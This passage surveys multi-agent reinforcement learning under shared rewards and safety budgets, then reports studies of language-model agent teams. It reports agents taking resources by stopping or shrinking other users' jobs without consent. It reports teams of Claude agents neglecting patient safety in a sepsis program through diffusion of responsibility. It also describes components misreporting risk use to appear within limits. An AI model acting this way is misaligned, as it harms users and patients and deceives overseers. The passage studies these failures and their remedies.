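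### Credit when the team changes

If agents join and leave during a task, credit can go to the wrong one. Suppose one firefighting agent weakens a fire and leaves to refill its tank, and another then puts the fire out. If the first agent's training record ends when it leaves, the record includes its work but not the reward.

Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) examined such cases in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*. They trained agents with MAPPO and deep Q-learning to fight simulated fires on a three-by-three grid. Rewards fell when agents had to leave for refills or repairs, when new fires broke out, and when equipment wore down, and they fell furthest when all three happened. Training was also noisier and took about 1.2 times as long.

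The researchers attribute this to misassigned credit, but they did not measure credit directly. With fewer firefighters and more fires, even perfectly trained agents would score lower. The experiment also treated an absent agent as one whose only available action was to do nothing. An ordinary Dec-POMDP can represent that, so the usual team gradient still applies, whereas newcomers with unknown policies are a harder problem.

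Wang, Li and colleagues addressed that problem in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026). In their setup, each episode starts with a new mix of agents that the algorithm trains and agents that it does not control. The researchers divide the team's value into a part that the trained agents produce among themselves and a part that involves the uncontrolled agents.

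Suppose a trained agent could earn 4 alone, an outside partner could earn 3 alone, and together they earn 10. The first part is 4 and the second is 6, made up of the partner's 3 and the 3 they gain by working together. The trained agent's Shapley value is 5.5. With another partner that also earns 3 alone but cooperates less well, the pair might earn only 7, and the trained agent's Shapley value would fall to 4 even though its policy is the same. If the partners' conventions clash, the pair might earn 5, less than the 7 they would earn separately. The theory excludes this case by assuming that groups never do worse together than apart.

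The method doesn't compute these values by removing agents. It gives agent i the reward

$$r_{i,t} = r_t - \sum_{j\ne i}\big(V_j(s_t) - \gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\big),$$

which is the team reward minus what the other agents were expected to contribute at that step. Suppose three agents' expected contributions are 5, 3 and 2, but the team earns 12 instead of 10. Their rewards are then 7, 5 and 4, so each receives its expected share plus the whole surprise of 2. The formula therefore doesn't identify who caused the surprise. But it also gives no agent a reason to take credit from the others, as the Shapley value did with the redundant rovers.

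Wang and colleagues tested the method on a predator-prey task and StarCraft battles, with outside teammates trained by five standard algorithms. They built the method on POAM, which learns to model its teammates and was introduced in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024). When the teammates came from new runs of familiar algorithms, and so had unfamiliar conventions, the new method beat plain POAM on every task except the largest battle. With teammates from algorithms not used in training, a variant that gave every agent the full team reward did about as well as the new method, or better, on most tasks. The confidence intervals were wide in both tests.

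## Components with their own objectives under a shared limit

Hanabi partners from different training runs share one score, even though they may misread each other's hints. In a larger system, each component may have its own reward and share only a limit on total risk or harm. How much of the theory still applies depends first on whether one decision-maker chooses all the actions or each component acts for itself.

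### Separate rewards, one decision-maker

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build a single agent out of several sub-agents. In a delivery robot, for example, one sub-agent could earn reward for speed and another lose reward for near-collisions. Each sub-agent learns its own action values and reports them to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. There is no credit to assign because every sub-agent observes its own reward. VDN also sums values, but it has to infer them from a single team reward.

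Suppose the total reward is the sum of the sub-agents' rewards and the arbitrator follows some policy π. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j^{\pi}(s,a).$$

If each sub-agent learns the value of the policy that the arbitrator follows, the sum of the sub-agents' values for an action is that action's true value for the whole system. Picking the action with the highest sum then improves the policy, and repeating this leads to the best policy for the total reward. Russell and Zimdars get this result with Sarsa, a learning rule that updates each value using the action the system takes next.

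Q-learning gives a different result. Each sub-agent then updates as if its own favourite action will come next, although the arbitrator may choose another. The sum becomes too high wherever the sub-agents disagree, because

$$\sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a').$$

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can paralyse a system. In the paper's example, the system can wait or pursue one of two goals, and pursuing either goal ends the task. Suppose the goals are worth 10 and 8, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the system waits, each sub-agent expects to get its own goal on the next step.

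| Action | Sub-agent 1's value | Sub-agent 2's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue goal 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pursue goal 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |

The arbitrator waits, and because the table is the same on the next step, it waits again. Random tie-breaking wouldn't help, because there is no tie. With Sarsa, the sub-agents would learn that a system that always waits earns nothing, so the value of waiting would fall until the arbitrator chose goal 1. From then on, sub-agent 1 would value waiting at 9 and sub-agent 2 at 0, for a total of 9, which is less than the 10 for acting immediately.

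A lower discount factor also prevents the paralysis, but it makes distant rewards count for less. For mazes with four reversible moves and no penalties, Laroche and colleagues prove that a factor of 1/3 or less is low enough to prevent it. At such a factor, a reward five steps away counts for less than half a percent of its value.

They tested three ways of learning the values in a maze game where the player collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. Sub-agents that assumed they would control later moves got stuck when the discount factor was high. When it was low, they scored well, but small amounts of noise made them unstable. Sub-agents that assumed random later moves avoided the ghosts so strongly that they failed to collect fruit near them. Sub-agents that predicted the arbitrator's actual choices scored well, even with noise. The proof that this last method finds the optimum requires every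 sub-agent to see the full state, but the sub-agents in the game did not.

Separate values also make decisions easier to explain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses them to show which trade-offs led an agent to prefer one action to another. But the arbitrator relies on the sub-agents to report their values accurately. If sub-agent 2 multiplied all its reports by three, pursuing goal 2 would appear to be worth 24, and the system would give up a value of 10 to get a value of 8.

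### Potential games

Without an arbitrator, each component chooses its own actions to raise its own reward. In general this need not settle down. If one agent gains by matching the other's choice and the other gains by mismatching, one of them always wants to switch. Independent improvement does work in a potential game, where a single function Φ tracks every agent's incentives. Let $J_i$ be agent i's expected return. For every agent and every change in its policy,

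$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

A game in which all agents share one reward is a potential game whose potential function Φ is the team's return. A one-step game with difference rewards is also a potential game, because when an agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team reward.

Whenever one agent improves its own return, Φ rises by the same amount. If there are finitely many deterministic policies and the agents make improving switches one at a time, they can never revisit an earlier joint policy, so they eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. Agents can also all take small gradient steps at once. The gradient of each agent's return is that agent's part of the gradient of Φ, so Peshkin and colleagues' argument about separate and joint gradients still applies, with Φ in place of the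 team's return.

But Φ need not be the total of the agents' returns. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, use a game in which factories choose between clean and dirty production at every step. Clean production earns a profit of 2 and dirty production 4. If any factory chooses dirty, all of them pay a pollution tax of 4 on the next step. The potential is the sum of all profits minus one tax payment, because each factory takes only its own tax bill into account. These are the long-run averages per step for four factories:

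| | Each factory's reward | Total reward | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| All dirty | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Both rows are equilibria. A factory that switches to dirty when all the others are clean drops from 2 to 0. A factory that switches to clean when all the others are dirty drops from 0 to −2, since it loses profit and still pays the tax. Even an algorithm that found the highest possible potential would choose the row with the lower total.

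### Splitting one unit of risk

A shared limit can cause a similar problem even when the potential Φ is the total gain. Suppose component 1 gains 10 for each unit of risk it uses, component 2 gains 4, and together they may use at most 1 unit. Neither affects the other's gain, so Φ is their total gain, $10x_1 + 4x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of risk they use.

Under a shared limit, two components are in equilibrium when neither can gain from a change in its own use that keeps the group within the limit. Every split that uses the whole unit is therefore an equilibrium, because neither component can use more without breaking the limit and neither would gain by using less.

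| Component 1's share | Component 2's share | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |

Alatur and colleagues proved that the safe joint policy with the highest potential is always an equilibrium, which here is the first row. But the components may also stop at any other split that uses the whole unit. If component 2 learns first and takes the whole unit, the total stays at 4. If both start from zero, follow their gradients and stop at the limit, they split the unit 10 to 4, for a total of about 8.3. A poor split can improve only if component 2 gives up risk before component 1 uses it, but component 2 loses 4 for every unit it gives up.

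Charging both components the same price solves this. Suppose each component can use at most 1 unit and pays 6 per unit. Component 1 then gains a net 4 per unit and uses the whole unit, while component 2 would lose 2 per unit and uses none. Any price between 4 and 10 has the same effect. Below 4, both components would use a full unit and exceed the limit, and above 10 neither would use any. The multiplier update from the payload case would therefore find a suitable price. The price-setter needs to measure only total use, not each component's gain.

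### When the price fails

Instead of setting a price, an allocator can have each component report what a unit is worth to it and give the unit to the highest bidder. If component 2 reports 12, it gets the unit and the total falls to 4. Charging the winner what the others lose removes the incentive to exaggerate. Component 1 would pay 4 for the unit, while component 2 would have to pay 10 for something worth 4 to it. This is the same idea as a difference reward, since each component's payoff includes its effect on everyone else.

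Such a charge works only if it counts in the component's own objective. If component 2's developer multiplies its training reward by three, a unit appears to be worth 12 to it, and a price of 6 no longer deters it. A component can also misreport its use of risk. If component 2 uses a full unit and reports none, the two components together use twice the permitted amount while the records show them within the limit.

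The price per unit also assumes that the harms add up. When they interact, the harm caused by one component depends on what the others do, so it has no fixed number of units to pay for. A difference charge can handle some of these cases. Let $R_i$ be component i's own reward, C the total harm and λ the price of harm, and give component i

$$u_i = R_i(a_i) - \lambda\,\big[C(a_i,a_{-i}) - C(c_i,a_{-i})\big],$$

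where $c_i$ is a harmless default action. If each component's reward depends only on its own action, this is a potential game with potential $\sum_i R_i - \lambda C$. A component that improves its own result therefore also improves the total gain minus the priced harm. Charging every component for the full harm would give the same incentives, but with more noise.

The weakness of difference rewards also applies here. If two components leak the same file, neither would reduce the harm by stopping alone, so neither is penalized and both may continue. It can also be impossible to find the right penalty, as Alatur and colleagues showed with a small game that has a duality gap.

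Someone has to measure the components' total use. If each component checks only that its own use is at most 1, together they can use 2. Holmström's teams had the opposite problem, because everyone could see the total but not who had contributed what. If harms are additive, fixed shares remove the need to track the total. With half a unit each, the components stay within the shared limit as long as each keeps to its own, but the total gain is 7 instead of 10.

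### Learning without taking turns

Alatur and colleagues' method for games with a shared limit lets only one agent change its policy at a time. Jordan and colleagues removed this restriction, so all the agents update together. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. It takes steps that raise its own reward while the estimated cost is low enough, and steps that lower the cost when it is too high. A further term keeps the new policies close to the previous ones.

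In the budget example, this alternation acts like a penalty on using risk. A reward step raises the two components' use of risk in proportion to their gains, by 10 and 4 small increments, and a cost step lowers each by one increment. Staying at the limit takes seven cost steps for every reward step. Over these eight steps, component 1's use rises by 3 increments and component 2's falls by 3, just as if a penalty of 7 had been subtracted from each component's gain.

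The general guarantee is weaker. Jordan and colleagues prove that at some point in the run the agents reach an approximate equilibrium, but not that it is a good one. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The game has a potential function, and all agents see the full state.
- All agents incur the same cost and can tell whether the group is within the limit.
- The agents start from a joint policy that is strictly within the limit.
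- From any safe policy, a nearby policy stays within the limit by some minimum margin.
- All agents run the same algorithm.

The last assumption is hard to meet when different developers build the components. The second assumption rules out cases where each component has information only about the harm it causes itself. Jordan and colleagues leave the case of different cost functions to future work.

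The limit also makes learning slower. Halving the permitted error raises the bound on the number of samples by a factor of about 128, compared with about 23 for the best cited result for independent learners without a limit. In simulations with two, four and eight factories, the method settled at an equilibrium that approximately met the limit, which capped how often factories could choose clean production to ensure a minimum output.

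### Staying within the limit during training

Jordan and colleagues' method can break the limit before it converges. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, propose one that does not. Each agent adds a term to its own reward that falls without bound as the group approaches the limit:

$$B_i = u_i + \eta \log(\text{remaining budget}).$$

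With a small enough step size, every joint policy along the way stays within the limit. This term also gives all components the same penalty per unit of budget used. In the budget example with η = 0.1, the penalty per unit is 0.1 divided by the remaining budget. Once less than 0.025 units remain, it exceeds 4 and component 2 begins to use less. The components settle when component 1 uses 0.99 units and component 2 uses none, for a total of 9.9.

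This good result depends on both components measuring their gains on the same scale. If component 2 counted each unit as worth 40, it would end up with nearly all the risk. The method would still find an equilibrium, so Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem would hold, but the true total would be close to 4.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also showed that equilibria exist under weaker conditions than earlier theorems required. Debreu's theorem required every agent to have a safe option whatever the others do. Rosen's required any mixture of two safe joint policies to be safe as well, which fails even in simple cases. Suppose two agents each choose an effort level between 0 and 1, and the product of the two may not exceed 0.15. The choices (1, 0.15) and (0.15, 1) are both safe, but halfway between them each agent chooses 0.575 and the product is 0.33. Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem covers this kind of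 limit, as long as each agent's own safe options form a convex set and the boundary is well behaved.

The learning method assumes exact gradients, a single-step game, and a starting point strictly within the limit. Finding such a starting point can be NP-hard. In a simulation, five users sent traffic through a network in which two links had limited capacity. The users reached an equilibrium and never exceeded either capacity.

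### Coordinating through a list of limits

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks*, Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman (2025) give each agent its own limit and adjust the limits during training. The agents are wireless devices that can process a task themselves, postpone it or send it to a shared server. The server is the best option for a single device, but it slows down when many devices use it at once.

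Device i may use the server in at most a fraction $\theta_i$ of time steps, and the devices share the list of all these limits. Learning takes place at three speeds:

1. Each device improves its own policy at a fixed price for using the server.
2. More slowly, each device adjusts its price so that it keeps to its limit.
3. More slowly still, the devices adjust the list of limits to reduce the total cost for the whole group.

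The devices don't observe each other's actions. Each assumes that the others use the server as often as their limits allow, and calculates the congestion penalty from the average number of users. This is exact if the penalty rises linearly with the number of users. Otherwise there is an error, and Fox and colleagues give a bound on it. Suppose n simultaneous users each incur a penalty of $n^2 - 1$, and a device has two neighbours that each independently use the server half the time. On average one neighbour is using it, so the device calculates a penalty of 3. The true average is 3.5, because the penalty is 8 when both neighbours are using the server and 0 when neither is.

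Fox and colleagues report better results than with central or fully independent learners, especially in large systems, but they describe their experiments as preliminary and limited to toy environments. Their theory assumes that a device's actions never change another device's state.

The devices are also only partly self-interested, because they adjust their limits to lower the group's total cost. Each device has to accept a stricter limit when this helps the others, and report honestly how changing its limit would affect it. Like the robots' budgets, the limits apply to averages, so they don't prevent overload at a particular moment. If ten devices independently use the server 10% of the time, the average is one user, but two or more use it at once in 26% of steps.

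### Central training with different rewards

Central training gives components with different rewards more information, but not a common goal. Each of MADDPG's critics, for example, still predicts only its own agent's return. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) tested how much central training helps when agents both cooperate and compete. They trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments, rewarding each agent with its own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, or one reward shared by all agents.

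In an environment modelled on Apple's app store, the best independent learner scored 8.1% higher than the best CTDE method when agents received only their own payoffs. CTDE led by 1.7% when partners' payoffs counted in part and by 3.5% when the reward was shared. Partly counting partners' payoffs, rather than ignoring them, changed the leader in 11 of the 20 environments. In nine of those, the lead passed from independent learners to CTDE, as it did here.

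The kind of game mattered too. The table compares the best method of each type when partners' payoffs counted in part.

| What links the agents | Leader | Lead (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dependence on each other's payoffs | CTDE | 4.8 | 2.8 to 6.7 |
| Trust that grows or shrinks with their actions | Independent | 7.7 | 2.8 to 13.1 |
| Joint production, with a temptation to free-ride | Independent | 11.8 | 6.6 to 19.4 |
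| Responses to each other's past actions | CTDE | 2.9 | −1.5 to 6.8 |

The last result is too uncertain to show which approach did better. Pant and Yu suggest that central critics struggle when agents' actions keep changing the relationship between them, but they did not test this explanation directly. ISAC was the best independent learner in all four rows, so its strengths may also explain some of the results. Comparing IPPO with MAPPO would largely avoid this problem.

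These experiments measured returns, not whether agents stayed within a common limit. To test the methods from the earlier cases directly, researchers would train components separately on their own rewards, give them one safety budget, and compare ways of assigning responsibility for total harm, such as difference charges or a COMA-style critic. Neither Pant and Yu nor the studies of learning under shared limits ran such a test. SafeDiSTL came closest, but its robots trained together on one team reward.

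### Who checks the whole system?

Studies of language-model agents provide indirect evidence about what happens when each component has its own task. Anthropic researchers reported earlier in 2026 that groups of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). All the agents in a team were copies of one Claude model with different instructions, and they were not trained together.

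In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with everyone else discharged at $500 each, the average would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

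Either a single agent or a team wrote the program. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents who would prevent a harm when acting alone fail to do so in a group. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, to notice missed patients, and to fix the problem after noticing it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap across all models fell from 24 points to 4, a reduction of 84%.

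This evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because another Claude model identified them from the transcripts while knowing how each program had performed. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on this one, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

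The remedies also suggest that responsibility for the whole system matters. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was on average 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with an ordinary team. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have worked by making the coders' individual decisions more cautious, since it did not lead to more testing.

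### Separate users, one budget

The members of those teams had different roles but the same overall goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different users and have no common goal. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs their jobs overnight, and all the jobs draw on one budget of language-model tokens. In a typical scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Users describe the deadlines and consequences of their own jobs, so the agents have to work out which jobs matter most.

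The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible total, averaged over the scenarios.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64 | 32 |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30 | 12 |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7 | 2 |

Part of the coordinator's advantage is that it reads every user's request. But agents in larger groups were also less likely to act. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in groups of 4 acted at least once, but only 10% did in groups of 16. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the shares were 82% and 25%.

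GPT and Qwen agents took resources from others by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than other episodes of the same scenario. The equivalent in the budget example is moving risk allowance from component 2 to component 1, which raises the total but leaves component 2's user worse off without their agreement.

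Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told the others what to do. Every version of the lead improved the results. When its instructions included ranking jobs by value, groups with four or eight users did even better than the coordinator.

A lead is not always necessary if the agents know which work is most valuable. In a second setting, four users' agents competed to get software fixes tested and merged before a deadline. Groups of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a coordinator. When the researchers gave every agent the priority order and a lead announced which fix to drop, groups reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone. Like a common price, the order let each agent judge whether its use of the shared resource was worthwhile. Both solutions assume that somebody has the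 authority to set priorities, which may not be true when the agents belong to different organisations.

Messages also have to arrive in time. In a third setting, agents placed a group order or booking for several users, under constraints such as a spending cap. One user had a special request, and that user's agent nearly always passed it on. But the agent placing the final order often did so before receiving the message. The researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

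Agents can also waste a shared resource because they all reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups running a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.1. The overall share of requests for each option hardly differed between these two conditions, so the different numbers helped by leading agents in the same group to make different choices. By contrast, a shared coin helped the two agents in Alatur and colleagues' game because they needed to choose the same action.
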